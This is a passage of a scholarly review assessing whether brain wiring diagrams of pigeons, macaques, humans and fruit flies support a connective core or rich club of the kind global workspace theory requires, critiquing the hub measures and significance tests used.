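| Arcopallium intermedium (AI) | premotor region | 42 | 0.184 | 0.65 | yes | yes |
| Nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) | counterpart in function of the prefrontal cortex | 37 | 0.154 | 0.64 | yes | yes |
| Arcopallium dorsale (AD) | premotor region | 31 | 0.089 | 0.62 | yes | yes |
| Area corticoidea dorsolateralis (CDL) | gateway between sensory areas and the hippocampus | 28 | 0.072 | 0.57 | no | no |
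| Area parahippocampalis (APH) | part of the hippocampal formation | 27 | 0.082 | 0.40 | no | no |
| Mesopallium dorsale (MD) | upper part of the mesopallium; not a hub | 21 | 0.043 | 0.53 | no | yes |

The two premotor regions send signals towards the brainstem and spinal cord but also receive input from the NCL and several senses. A region's betweenness is the fraction of shortest paths between pairs of other regions that pass through it, which is about 18 per cent for the AI.

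These rankings have no obvious break after the fifth region. By betweenness, the large drop comes after the AI and the NCL, and the lateral septum, in sixth place with 0.062, is close behind the CDL. The agreement between the rankings also depends on a tie. Four regions with 12 outputs each are tied for the last three places in the top ten. They include the APH, which was classed as a hub, and the dorsomedial nucleus of the hippocampus, which is in the top ten for inputs but, unlike the APH, not in the published top ten for outputs.

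The paper classifies all five hubs as connector hubs because their participation coefficients exceed 0.3, the conventional threshold. But more than half of the 52 regions exceed it, and the APH ranks only 29th. The nidopallium frontolaterale has the highest coefficient, 0.71, but isn't a hub. A high participation coefficient therefore does little to distinguish the hubs in this matrix.

K-core decomposition is no more selective at first. About half of the forebrain is in the innermost k-core, where each region has at least 10 connections with others in the core. Dividing this core into sub-shells narrows the set. The AI, NCL, CDL and APH are in the innermost sub-shell, and the AD is in the next. But these two sub-shells also contain six regions that are not hubs. One of them, the hyperpallium laterale, is in the innermost sub-shell even though it has only 12 connections, compared with the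 AD's 31.

The two remaining measures, which require the members to connect densely to one another, exclude the CDL and the APH. The rich club consists of the AI, the NCL and the AD, and the knotty centre also includes the MD. All 12 possible connections among these four regions exist, so adding the MD to the rich club increases its total betweenness without reducing its density. The five hubs have more betweenness in total, but only 10 of the 20 possible connections among them exist, so the knotty centre scores about 1.6 times as high as the five hubs.

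Shanahan and colleagues say that the rich club and the knotty centre give "qualified support" to their choice of the five hubs as the connective core. This overstates the support, because Shanahan and Wildie had introduced knotty-centrality the year before as a way of finding a brain's connective core, and in the pigeon it selects a different set. The paper's main conclusion is that the core includes prefrontal-like and hippocampal structures. Every measure supports including the prefrontal-like structures, but including the hippocampal ones depends on defining the core by hubs and not by how densely they connect to each other.

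Whether the APH belongs to the core matters for workspace theory, because it determines whether part of the memory system is in the workspace or memory is one of the specialised processes that compete for access to it. Zacks and Jablonka's proposal for basal vertebrates, which places the workspace in the counterpart of the hippocampus, would fit much better if the APH is in the core.

### How the hubs connect

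Half of the possible connections among the five hubs are missing, and all of the missing ones are between modules. The AI, the NCL and the AD belong to the associative module, and the CDL and the APH belong to the cortico-hippocampal module. All 8 possible connections between hubs in the same module exist, but only 2 of the 12 between hubs in different modules do, one from the AI to the APH and one back. The evidence for both comes from a single study by Casini, Bingman and Bagnoli, published in 1986.

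On this evidence, the pigeon has two groups of hubs with a narrow link between them. The link is not essential for communication, because signals can also pass between the groups through regions outside the core. For example, the route from the CDL to the NCL takes three steps through other hubs but only two through the MD. These alternative routes make the forebrain more robust, but they are a difficulty for Shanahan, whose explanation of why coalitions compete depends on the core being a bottleneck for traffic between modules.

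The rich club might be a by-product of the division into two modules. Its three members all belong to the associative module, and regions in the same module are by definition densely connected to one another. The random networks that Shanahan and colleagues used for comparison keep each region's numbers of inputs and outputs, but not the modules. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing the pigeon network with random networks that have the same modules as well as the same numbers of inputs and outputs for each region.

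The paper also doesn't test whether the rich club is statistically significant. It counts a set as a rich club if the normalised coefficient is above 1, and the six-node network shows how easily an ordinary edge can pass that test. The authors generated 200 random networks and could have reported how many of them had at least as many connections among their top three regions. In a random network, the probability of a connection is roughly the sender's out-degree times the receiver's in-degree, divided by the total number of connections. From the NCL to the AD this gives 18 × 15 / 344, or 0.78, and the other five possible connections in the rich club have even higher values, two of them above 1. The formula overestimates when degrees are this high, but random networks with the pigeon's degrees would clearly contain several of these six connections too.

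The same gap affects the knotty centre. Shanahan and Wildie's index would show whether its score is higher than expected from the degrees, but the pigeon paper reports only which regions belong to it. The evidence for the hubs is stronger, since nobody disputes that the AI has 42 recorded connections and the average region about 13. It is still uncertain whether the hubs connect to each other more than hubs usually do, as they would need to do to form a core.

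### Could the pigeon's core broadcast?

Counting the core's connections in the published table gives an idea of how far a broadcast from it could reach. The five hubs send direct connections to more than three quarters of the other 47 regions and receive them from about 70 per cent. They can reach all but five within two steps. The regions without direct input from a hub include the olfactory bulb and parts of the primary visual and auditory areas. The striatum and the ventral pallidum, which mostly receive input from the pallium, are among the regions that send nothing directly to a hub.

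Each hub also has at least 12 inputs and 12 outputs, so each both collects and distributes signals. A signal entering any hub has a route through the others to the rest of the core. The wiring therefore meets the necessary condition for broadcast. But five regions with 82 outputs between them would reach a large part of the forebrain however their connections were arranged, so meeting this condition does not show that the core evolved for broadcast.

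The measures can also overstate a link's importance. Betweenness assumes that signals take the shortest route and that all connections are equal. If the pathway from the AI to the APH consisted of only a few fibres, it would still count as the only direct link between the two groups of hubs, and all the shortest paths that use it would count towards both regions' betweenness. Because inhibitory pathways count the same as excitatory ones, a region that mainly silences its targets could have the highest out-degree in the forebrain without broadcasting any content.

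### Missing pathways

Most later tracer work has been on crows, which are songbirds and only distantly related to pigeons. In *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*, Kersten, Moll and colleagues (2024) injected both kinds of tracer into the NCL of carrion crows. They confirmed its connections with several senses and found an input from the hippocampal formation that pigeon studies had not reported. In the 2013 matrix, none of the three hippocampal regions connects to the NCL in either direction. If pigeons also have this pathway, and if it starts in the APH, then the two groups of hubs are linked at a second point and the case for counting the APH as part of the core is stronger. The pathway could also be a difference between crows and pigeons, and only a new tracer injection in pigeons could settle the question.

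Kersten and colleagues also report neurons in the arcopallium that project to the NCL on both sides of the brain. The pigeon matrix cannot represent this finding because it merges left and right. Moll, Kersten and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Anatomical Links Between the Crow's Nidopallium Caudolaterale and Its Song System*, traced projections from the crow's NCL to the striatum and to a dorsal part of the intermediate arcopallium. The pigeon matrix also contains pathways from the NCL to both structures, and the crow study adds that the projections are dense.

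A larger gap is that the matrix omits everything outside the telencephalon, including the thalamus, which Baars and colleagues treat as a single system with the cortex. In *Morphology, biochemistry and connectivity of Cluster N and the hippocampal formation*, a tracer study of garden warblers, injections into part of the hyperpallium labelled neurons in other parts of the hyperpallium and in the visual thalamus. A forebrain matrix would include the connections within the hyperpallium but omit those with the thalamus. Two forebrain regions that look unconnected in the pigeon matrix might therefore communicate through the thalamus. If the matrix included such routes, some shortest paths would no longer pass through the hubs, and the thalamus itself might turn out to be a hub.

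Missing data weaken some of the results more than others. Moving the AI or the NCL out of the top of the rankings would take a great many new pathways, but two or three could change the membership of the knotty centre or bring the APH into the rich club. Shanahan and colleagues expected others to refine the data and predicted that their main findings, including a core with hippocampal and prefrontal-like structures, would survive. That prediction is safer for the prefrontal-like part, because there are so few connections between the two groups of hubs.

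### The argument from birds and mammals

The pigeon data matter most to workspace theory because the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago. Their forebrains look very different, so if both have the same kind of network, this might be because intelligent behaviour requires it.

Shanahan and colleagues regard four of the pigeon's five modules as counterparts of modules in the human brain, and only the auditory one has no match. The human modules occupy compact areas, whereas the members of the pigeon's modules are scattered across the forebrain. Among the hubs, the NCL, the AI and the AD correspond to prefrontal and premotor hubs in primates, the CDL to the cingulate cortex, and the APH to hubs in and around the parahippocampal cortex.

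The similarity extends to small patterns of connections, known as motifs. Seven motifs of three or four regions are far more common in the pigeon than in random networks with the same degrees, and three of the seven are also unusually common in both cats and macaques. The simplest of these three is a chain in which one region exchanges signals with two others that have no direct connection. The middle region can link the other two while they remain separate, as a workspace would on a larger scale. But these chains are not evidence of a core, because a network could contain thousands of them without having one.

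Regions in two species are homologous if the species inherited them from a common ancestor, and analogous if the regions only have similar functions. The hippocampal formation is probably homologous in birds and mammals, so its similar position in the two networks is probably inherited too. The NCL, the AI and the AD are probably not homologous to the prefrontal and premotor cortex, so the authors infer that any similarity in their network positions may be due to convergent evolution. They hypothesize that similar selective pressures produced similar networks in groups of animals with high cognitive abilities.

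The way the counterparts were matched weakens this reasoning. The CDL resembles the cingulate cortex because the two have similar patterns of connections, so finding that both are hubs is hardly an independent discovery. The same applies in part to the NCL, but its likeness to the prefrontal cortex also rests on recordings of its neurons, its chemistry and its function, which makes the comparison more informative.

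The two brains also did not evolve completely independently. The paper's introduction cites evidence that certain groups of cells in the bird pallium are homologous to cells in layers 4 and 5 of the mammalian cortex, and that the sensory pathways into the forebrain are very similar in birds and mammals. A common ancestor with these pathways may have passed on the outline of the network, in which different regions later became hubs. The resemblance would then be partly inherited even for regions that are not homologous.

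Numerical comparisons between the species need even more caution. When Shanahan and Wildie applied their index to cats and humans, the cat's cortex had the more pronounced knotty centre. They pointed out that researchers had mapped the two brains with different methods and that networks of different size and density are hard to compare, and they did not conclude that cats have the better workspace. In their view, a legitimate comparison needs matrices of the same kind and closer attention to connection strength. The same objection applies to the pigeon's small-world index, which lies between those of the cat and the macaque.

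The main weakness of the convergence argument is that it lacks a control group. Showing that a core goes with high cognitive ability requires a comparison with animals of lower ability. The pigeon's was the first connectome of any vertebrate other than a mammal, so there was no lizard or fish connectome to compare it with. If a lizard's forebrain turned out to have an equally pronounced core, the core might be an old feature of vertebrate brains that has little to do with intelligence. Birds and mammals could also have arrived at the same layout because it saves space and energy, as Shanahan acknowledged.

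Comparing crows with pigeons would be a useful test of what the connective core does. Many of the feats the paper cites as evidence of birds' intelligence, such as making tools and planning for future needs, come from crows and their relatives. Pigeons have impressive memories and can discriminate numbers, but they don't bend wire into hooks as the crow Betty did. If the connective core makes new combinations of behaviour possible, as Shanahan argued from Betty's example, crows should have a more pronounced core than pigeons. In 2023 Kaiser still described the pigeon connectome as the only one available for a bird. A test would require tracer data for a crow's whole forebrain, divided into comparable regions and scored in the same way.

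## Rich-club studies of cat, monkey, rodent and human brains

Researchers have found rich clubs in the brains of cats, macaques, rats and humans, and some have compared these clubs to a workspace. The mammalian data are more extensive than the pigeon data, and the best studies include the significance test that the pigeon study lacked. But later tracer work showed that the macaque cortex has far more connections than researchers had assumed in the early studies, and the usual test can hardly detect a rich club in such a dense network. In humans, which regions belong to the club depends on the atlas and the imaging method, and in a whole-brain map from 2025, most of the club lies below the cortex.

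### The cat and the macaque

The first neuronal rich club was found in the cat. In 2010 Gorka Zamora-López and colleagues reported, from tracer data, that the hubs of the cat's cortex form a module of their own on top of the others, and they proposed that this module combines information from different senses. Kim and Min describe the other modules as visual, auditory, somatosensory-motor and fronto-limbic.

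Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2012), in *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*, made a more detailed case for a rich club in the macaque. They started from a matrix that Dharmendra Modha and Raghavendra Singh had compiled from 410 tracer studies in the CoCoMac database. Removing everything outside the cortex left 242 regions and 4,090 directed connections, 7 per cent of the possible number. They tested for a rich club at every degree threshold, comparing the network with 10,000 random networks that had the same in-degrees and out-degrees.

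This produced 14 nested rich clubs with between 12 and 45 members. The 12 regions of the smallest club have 64 per cent of the possible connections among themselves. Six are in the prefrontal cortex (areas 9, 11, 12l, 12o, 13a and 46), two in and around the anterior cingulate cortex (24 and 32), two in the parietal cortex (7b and LIP) and two in the temporal lobe (TF and TH). The p-value for this club, corrected for the number of sets tested, is 0.045, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. A club of 34 regions, with 43 per cent of the possible connections, has the strongest statistical support (p = 0.008).

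The pigeon's rich club may be a by-product of a single module, but this is much less plausible for the macaque's. The macaque's cortex divides into five modules, and both the 12-region and 34-region clubs have members in all five. Hubs that link all the modules are closer to what a workspace would need.

Harriger and colleagues also counted how many of the shortest paths between regions outside a rich club pass through it. Their random networks show how many would do so just because of how many connections the club's members have.

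| Shortest paths between non-members | Macaque | Random networks with the same degrees |
|---|---|---|
| pass through a member of the 12-region club | 58.4% | 49.9% |
| use a connection between two of its members | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| pass through a member of the 34-region club | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| use a connection between two of its members | 41.6% | 28.4% |

Most of the traffic through the clubs therefore comes from the number of connections their members have. The arrangement of the connections adds 6 to 9 percentage points to the share of paths that touch a member. It matters more for connections between members, and almost doubles their share in the smaller club.

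The clubs are also less of a bottleneck than these shares suggest. Harriger and colleagues found 479,036 shortest paths between 58,322 ordered pairs of regions, so the average pair has about eight equally short routes. More than 40 per cent of the routes between non-members avoid the smaller club. Shanahan's explanation of why coalitions compete requires them to depend on the same few nodes, but the macaque matrix has many routes around them.

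Tracers show the direction of each path, so Harriger and colleagues could also compare the paths entering and leaving each member. In the larger club, areas 11, 14, 32 and F7, all in the frontal lobe, receive at least 25 per cent more paths than they send out. The entorhinal cortex, part of the insula and area 24c do the reverse. The macaque's core therefore has the receivers and senders that a core needs, with routes between them. But if frontal areas mainly collect signals, that fits poorly with a theory in which the prefrontal cortex does much of the broadcasting.

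However, this pattern may be an artefact, because this matrix, like the pigeon one, does not distinguish untested connections from absent ones. An area injected only with retrograde tracer would appear to have many inputs and few outputs, whatever its real connections.

The regions also overlap, because the database combines atlases that divide the cortex differently. For example, the matrix lists area 10 alongside its parts 10d, 10m, 10o and 10v. The 34-region club includes areas 46 and 46v, areas 13 and 13a, and areas 24, 24b and 24c. It therefore covers fewer than 34 distinct regions, and if two studies reported the same pathway under different names, it may count twice towards the club's density.

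### From a rich club to a workspace

Martijn van den Heuvel and Olaf Sporns had found a human rich club the year before, using diffusion MRI. It consisted of 12 of the 82 regions in their map: the precuneus, superior frontal cortex, superior parietal cortex, hippocampus, thalamus and putamen on both sides of the brain. They and their colleagues published a second study in 2012. According to Kim and Min, 69 per cent of the shortest paths in that study ran through the rich club, which accounted for 40 per cent of the network's communication cost. A connection's communication cost is its length multiplied by the number of shortest paths that use it. Like the macaque figures, the 69 per cent means little without a comparison with random networks.

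The researchers inferred the rich club's function from its position in the network. De Reus and van den Heuvel (2014), in *Simulated rich club lesioning in brain networks*, assume that brain function depends on communication between different domains, and they see densely interconnected hubs as one potential basis for that communication. Harriger and colleagues point out that the macaque's rich club joins modules that would otherwise have few connections with each other. They also found that a typical path passes through regions of increasing degree, often reaching the club near the path's midpoint, and then through regions of decreasing degree to its target. In a global workspace, signals from many specialised processes would similarly converge on the core and spread out again.

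In both species, the club's connections tend to be longer than others, and long fibres take a lot of material and energy to build and run. A brain would be unlikely to keep such connections unless they were useful. But they could be useful in many ways other than broadcasting, and a fast link between just two distant regions would require as much material and energy as a broadcasting system.

Harriger and colleagues write that a dense group of regions that attracts and disperses signal traffic is "reminiscent of proposals of an integrative core or 'workspace'" in theories of cognition and consciousness. They add that if the connectome is important in shaping the flow of information, such a core "may prove to be a crucial anatomical substrate" for integrative processes. They present this as a hypothesis about the shape of the network, and their data have no bearing on whether the rich club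 has a small capacity or whether contents compete for it.

### A much denser cortex

The macaque result depends on which connections the matrix records as absent. Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, reviewed Markov's tracer survey of 29 of the macaque's 91 cortical areas, which was designed to test every possible connection among them. The group counted the labelled neurons from each injection and found that 66 per cent of the possible connections exist, more than nine times the density of the matrix that Harriger and colleagues used.

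The injections revealed 36 per cent more connections than earlier studies reported. The newly found pathways tend to contain few neurons and to run between distant areas, so they are easy to miss. Such pathways matter for theories about communication across the whole cortex.

Researchers already knew that the older data had gaps. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen recorded 32 per cent of the possible connections among 32 visual areas and predicted that the figure would rise to 45 per cent if anatomists tested the rest. Later compilations added more areas but counted untested connections as absent, which lowered the connection density to between 5 and 25 per cent.

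Markov and colleagues calculated that excluding pathways with fewer than 10 labelled neurons per injection as too small to count would still leave a density of 53 per cent. More than a third of the excluded pathways had already appeared in earlier publications, so this rule would discard connections that the older databases accepted.

High density makes a rich club almost impossible to detect with the usual coefficient, because no set can have a density above 1. If random rewiring connects the hubs at a density of 0.9, the normalised coefficient cannot exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11, even when every hub is connected to every other. Harriger and colleagues noted that their test worked because the low density of their matrix left enough room to rearrange the connections.

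Some of the researchers who produced the denser data later applied the rich-club test to the 29 areas. The normalised coefficient rose slightly above 1 but stayed below 1.1. On this evidence, the macaque's most connected areas are barely more connected to each other than expected from their degrees.

The same group nevertheless found a core by looking instead for cliques, sets of areas in which every possible connection exists. The 13 largest cliques contain 10 areas each and together involve only 17 of the 29 areas. Among the 17, 92 per cent of the possible connections exist, compared with 49 per cent among the other 12 areas and 54 per cent between the two groups. A random network with the same number of areas and connections would almost never contain such a core.

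The two results are compatible because the clique analysis compares the cortex with random networks that preserve only the total number of connections, while the rich-club test uses random networks that also preserve each area's degree. The cortex has a dense core, but the high degrees of the core areas may be enough to explain why they connect to each other.

This distinction is less important for workspace theory than it sounds, because a core that exists because its members have many connections could pass on signals just as well as one that is more densely connected than chance predicts. The missing rich club mainly weakens the argument that evolution has favoured connections between hubs because they aid integration.

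The new density causes a more serious problem for the idea that all communication between areas depends on a small core. The core contains 17 of the 29 areas, so it is not small. If two thirds of all possible connections exist, at most a third of the pairs of areas need an intermediary to exchange signals, compared with 93 per cent in the older matrix. Even outside the core, about half of the possible connections exist. Mashour and colleagues cite these data as evidence for a dense core, but the data also show many routes that bypass it.

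Defenders of the rich club have two good replies, the first of which is that density depends on the size of the regions. Two large areas count as connected if any part of one projects to any part of the other. Dividing both in half may leave some pairs of halves unconnected. The 242 regions in the older matrix are smaller on average than the 91 areas in the newer survey, so even a complete map of them might have a density below 66 per cent. This doesn't make the published result reliable, though, because nobody knows which zeros in the older matrix represent connections that are really absent.

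The other reply is that connection strength matters. Connections in the macaque cortex vary in strength by five orders of magnitude, and a few strong ones might form a core that is missed by mapping only whether connections exist. Harriger and colleagues called for data on connection strength. But which areas belong to a weighted rich club depends on how they are ranked. In the 29-area network, ranking by number of outputs gives a club of six areas in parietal, temporal and frontal cortex. Ranking by total input strength gives 11 areas, including V1, V2 and V4, which handle early stages of vision. These three qualify because they have very strong connections with their neighbours, and few theorists would place a workspace there.

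Markov and colleagues describe the cortex as a bow tie. The core is the knot, and the other areas form two fans, grouped by whether their pathways to and from the core run mainly up or down the cortical hierarchy. In this model too, signals converge on a core and spread out from it, so both sides of the dispute accept that the macaque cortex has a core. They disagree about how small it is and whether its internal connections need a special explanation.

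The mouse's cortex is also densely connected. Even by the lower estimates, about half of the possible connections within one hemisphere exist, so a rich club has little room to stand out. *Topological organization of connectivity strength in the rat connectome* reports a significant rich club in the rat, but only for degree thresholds from 50 to 52. The study separately identifies 14 potential hubs, which ranked in the top 30 per cent on at least four of five measures of centrality. They include prelimbic, anterior cingulate and secondary motor cortex, which resemble the macaque's hubs, but also the piriform cortex, which processes smells at an early stage.

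### Human maps that disagree

Harriger and colleagues took the agreement between the macaque and human results as a sign that the rich club is robust, since the two studies used very different methods. But both methods tend to miss weak connections, as the team acknowledged for diffusion MRI, so the results could agree because both maps leave out the same kind of pathway.

Researchers cannot inject tracers into people to check which tracts in a human map are real. *The NonHuman Primate Neuroimaging & Neuroanatomy Project* (Hayashi, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to solve this problem with macaques and marmosets. Six laboratories scan more than 100 animals with methods adapted from human studies, inject tracers into some of them and compare the two kinds of map. Until such comparisons show which errors are common, human studies must use rules to decide which tracts to keep.

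A stricter threshold removes more false tracts but also more real, weak ones. Reconstruction software is also biased towards short tracts, so a single threshold for the whole brain removes too many of the long-distance connections that a workspace would need.

Grayson, Ray and colleagues (2014), in *Structural and Functional Rich Club Organization of the Brain*, addressed some of these problems by removing links between adjacent regions and keeping only the remaining links found in at least half of the participants. This left 5.6 per cent of the possible connections in the adults. Their map divided the cortex into 219 regions, between the 82 and 1,170 used in earlier studies. They found a rich club in 14 adults and in 14 children, with members in the medial frontal and medial parietal cortex, the insula and the inferior temporal cortex. These results support the earlier human findings for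 the medial frontal and parietal cortex, but provide no evidence about the hippocampus, thalamus or putamen, which the map left out.

Whether such regions appear in the club depends heavily on the method. In *Abnormal Anatomical Rich-Club Organization and Structural–Functional Coupling*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, 18 of the 43 club members are in the hippocampus, basal ganglia and thalamus. This club consists of all regions with a degree above 10, so its size also depends on that cut-off.

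Kocher, Gleichgerrcht and colleagues (2015), in *Individual variability in the anatomical distribution of nodes*, looked for a separate rich club in each of 43 healthy adults. They divided the brain into 82 regions, as van den Heuvel and Sporns had done in 2011, and kept the strongest 5 per cent of links in each person. The right putamen belonged to the rich club in 7 per cent of participants and the left putamen in 2 per cent, although both were members in the 2011 study. The hippocampus was a member in 81 per cent of participants on each side, and the thalamus in about 60 per cent. Since both studies used the same number of regions, the difference in the putamen results is probably due to other choices, such as how the researchers selected tracts and corrected for region size.

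Kocher and colleagues conclude that membership is markedly consistent across healthy people. The most frequent member, the right lateral occipital cortex, was in the club in 91 per cent of participants. But the average club contained 45 of the 82 regions, so a region could be a member in most people without being special. The clubs were this large because Kocher and colleagues counted any region above a degree at which the normalised coefficient exceeded 1, without testing for significance. A club of this size is hard to see as a limited-capacity exchange.

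The second most frequent member was the right pericalcarine cortex, at 88 per cent. It contains the primary visual cortex, which most workspace theorists would class as a specialised processor. The measures also pick out the rat's piriform cortex and the macaque's early visual areas, which the theory would not predict either.

The size of the club also varied, with a standard deviation of 13 members. This variation could reflect differences between brains or measurement error, and separating the two would require repeated scans of each person. Either way, a core found in a group average, such as the one Grayson and colleagues report, may not match any individual's core.

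### A rich club below the cortex

Human maps have often represented each structure below the cortex as a single node. This exaggerates the structure's importance, because a node for the whole thalamus has all the connections of its separate nuclei, even though those nuclei project to different parts of the cortex. Salhi, Kora and colleagues (2022) provide an extreme example in *Network analysis of the human structural connectome including the brainstem*. They extended a standard map from 84 structures to 104, with the brainstem as one node. In data from 100 adults, the brainstem ranked first on all three of their measures of centrality, and it still ranked high after they corrected for its volume. They did not test for a rich club.

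Schulte, Senden and colleagues (2025), in *The global communication pathways of the human brain*, avoided the problem by dividing the brain more finely. Their map has 360 regions in the cortex, 125 in the cerebellum and 233 in nine structures below the cortex, including 38 in the thalamus and 47 in the brainstem. They combined diffusion data from 32 people into one network, in which a cortical region is about as likely to connect to a region below the cortex (24 per cent) as to another cortical region (23 per cent). The best division of the network, into five modules, also crosses anatomical boundaries. One module contains the entire cerebellum and many regions of the brainstem, and another combines frontal and posterior cortex with most of the hippocampus and thalamus.

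Of the 100 regions with the most connections, 60 are subcortical, 40 are cortical and none is in the cerebellum. All nine subcortical structures contain some of these hubs, so the result does not depend on the thalamus alone. The 100 hubs share 93 per cent of the possible connections among them. When Schulte and colleagues raised the degree threshold, mostly cortical regions dropped out, and subcortical regions made up even more of the club's innermost part.

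Much of that 93 per cent follows from the hubs' degrees. Each of the 100 hubs has more than 256 connections, and the whole network has about 51,500. By the rule of thumb used for the pigeon, a random network would link two regions with 257 connections each with a probability of about 0.64, and two regions with 301 each with a probability of 0.88. These estimates are somewhat too high for such well-connected regions, but they show that 93 per cent is weak evidence of a rich club by itself. Schulte and colleagues plot a comparison with random networks of the same degrees, but they base their case for a rich club mainly on the density among the hubs, which rises to 1.

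The researchers also chose the network's density, keeping the strongest connections of each length until they had 20 per cent of all possible connections. This protects long tracts from the bias towards short ones. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the number of connections is not a finding about the brain.

False tracts are a greater worry. Schulte and colleagues removed about 13 per cent of the initial connections because anatomists know that the cerebellum does not have them. Most of these ran directly between the cerebellum and the cortex, which actually communicate through relays, so the software had evidently traced fibres past the relays. The researchers had no comparable list of impossible connections outside the cerebellum. Many large fibre bundles pass close to the thalamus and basal ganglia on their way to and from the cortex, and if the software wrongly ended some of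 them there, these structures would look more connected than they are.

To estimate how much the hubs matter, Schulte and colleagues simulated damage to the network. Removing the 30 leading subcortical hubs reduced the influence between the network's main divisions by 50 per cent, and removing the 30 leading cortical hubs reduced it by 24 per cent. Part of this difference follows from the network's structure. The subcortical hubs have more connections, so removing them eliminates more connections. Any signal between the cortex and the cerebellum also has to go through a subcortical region, because the two are not directly connected.

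Schulte and colleagues link their finding to the workspace more strongly than Harriger and colleagues did. The structures below the cortex contain only 0.8 per cent of the brain's neurons, whereas the cerebellum contains 80 per cent and has no hub among the top 100. Schulte and colleagues therefore call the subcortical part of the club a "critical network bottleneck", where signals converge on a small number of neurons whose activity is then broadcast. This is the closest any of the mammalian studies comes to evidence of limited capacity. But a small number of neurons may still carry many separate signals in parallel, and diffusion MRI does not record the direction of connections, so it cannot show that signals converge on these neurons or spread out from them.

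Whether a region's output is excitatory or inhibitory also matters. The caudate, putamen, nucleus accumbens and pallidum make up 68 of the 233 subcortical regions, and their output neurons are mostly inhibitory. Such neurons are poor candidates for spreading a content to many processes. They might instead contribute to the competition by suppressing all contents but one, but the map can't be used to distinguish between these roles.

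### Where this leaves prefrontal and parietal theories

If membership of the rich club is evidence of a role in the workspace, the 2025 result means that the evidence now favours structures below the cortex over the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Anyone who rejects that premise must also give up the earlier findings of prefrontal and parietal hubs as support for the theory. Those findings also partly reflect the choice of map, since the main macaque analysis and the study by Grayson and colleagues included only the cortex.

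Mashour and colleagues can avoid the dilemma because they define the workspace partly by its cells, the large pyramidal neurons of the cortex. This definition excludes neurons in the thalamus and basal ganglia, however many connections they have. Mashour and colleagues could therefore say that the subcortical hubs support the workspace without belonging to it. The case for the prefrontal cortex would then depend on its cell types and on recordings of its activity, with little support from the rich club.

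These findings are easier to explain for Baars and colleagues, who treat the cortex and thalamus as one system and think the workspace can form in different places. But even they might not have expected hubs in the amygdala, pallidum and brainstem. The hubs in the hippocampus fit accounts like Zacks and Jablonka's, which give the memory system a central place in the workspace of other vertebrates.

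In the macaque, by contrast, the rich club was almost entirely cortical. Harriger and colleagues repeated their analysis on a whole-brain matrix of about 350 regions and found an innermost rich club of 10 cortical regions. The mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus was the only subcortical region to join at any level. The two species may differ, but the methods are a more likely explanation. Untested connections counted as absent in the macaque matrix, which would make less thoroughly studied structures look isolated. False tracts in the human map may have made structures look more connected than they are.

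Schulte and colleagues cite clinical evidence for their view. Patients with subcortical damage are more likely to fall into a coma, and less likely to recover consciousness, than patients with cortical damage alone. This shows that some subcortical structures are important for consciousness. But if a person must be awake before any content can enter the workspace, damage to the structures that keep the brain awake would have these effects wherever the workspace is.

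Better tracer data would help resolve the conflict, but the work under way will supply only part of it. Hayashi and colleagues plan to inject retrograde tracer into 139 areas of macaque cortex and count the labelled neurons throughout the brain. This will show which subcortical regions project to the cortex and how strong those projections are. Anatomists would also have to inject tracers below the cortex to learn what those regions receive from it and how they connect to one another.

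## Neuron-by-neuron wiring diagrams of the fly and the worm

Electron microscopy largely avoids two problems of human brain maps, which contain false tracts and don't show which way connections run. The cores it has revealed in two small animals are very different. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, a core of 11 neurons lies on most of the routes from the senses to the muscles. The adult fruit fly has a rich club of about 40,000 neurons, which is only slightly denser than chance predicts and hardly acts as a bottleneck.

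### A rich club with 40,000 members

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presents a whole-brain connectome of a female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang et al., 2024) analyses a version of it with 127,978 neurons. Software had found the synapses and people could not check them all, so the analysis counts a connection only if it has at least five synapses. This leaves 2,613,129 of the 14.7 million connections. The average neuron has about 20 inputs and 20 outputs, so the chance that one neuron connects to another is about 1 in 6,000. In the worm, the chance is 222 times as high.

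To look for a rich club, Lin and colleagues calculated the rich-club coefficient at each threshold of total degree (inputs plus outputs) and normalised it against 100 random networks with the same in-degrees and out-degrees. Researchers often accept a rich club if the excess over chance is large compared with the variation among the random networks. Random networks of this size hardly vary, so even a tiny excess would pass that test. Lin and colleagues instead required an excess of 1 per cent.

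The network meets this requirement above a degree of 37. The 40,218 neurons above that threshold, 31 per cent of the total, make up the rich club. Two of them are 5.4 times as likely to be connected as two neurons picked from the whole brain. Nearly all of this difference follows from the large number of connections these neurons have. The excess over random networks with the same degrees is about 1 per cent at this threshold, so those networks would reach a figure above 5.3. The excess peaks at only 2.76 per cent, at a degree of 75.

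The excess also disappears among neurons with a degree of 93 or more, where connections are no more common than chance predicts. The fly's most connected neurons are therefore not the ones most closely linked to each other, as would be expected in a connective core.

Lin and colleagues then repeated the test for inputs and outputs separately. Ranking neurons by in-degree gave a rich club for in-degrees between 10 and 54. Ranking them by out-degree gave none, because neurons with many outputs have fewer connections with each other than in the random networks, at every out-degree threshold. In a global workspace, we would expect these neurons to be densely interconnected, because those best placed to broadcast would need to share the winning content among themselves. Otherwise, different parts of the core could broadcast different things.

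### Holding the brain regions fixed

Unlike the pigeon study, the fly study tests whether the rich club is a by-product of larger divisions of the brain. Lin and colleagues assigned each neuron to one of 78 brain regions, based on where most of its output synapses are. They then built random networks that preserve each neuron's degree and the number of connections within and between regions. The fly's high-degree neurons are no more densely connected to each other than those in the random networks.

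| Feature | Value in the fly | Ratio to random networks with the same degrees | Ratio when the links between regions are also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of connections within the rich club | 0.00087 | about 1.01 | no higher than 1 |
| Chance that a connection has a counterpart in the opposite direction | 0.138 | 43.8 | 7.2 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.046 | 7.6 | 2.9 |

Lin and colleagues infer that connections between regions contribute to the rich club. The club may also largely result from where its neurons are located. Compared with the brain as a whole, the club has a larger share of neurons from the central brain and a smaller share of neurons confined to the optic lobes, which process vision. Neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. Only 3 per cent of pairs have branches within 50 micrometres of each other, but these pairs account for 71 per cent of all connections. Neurons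 concentrated in the same regions will therefore connect more often than their degrees alone predict, even if having a high degree makes no further difference.

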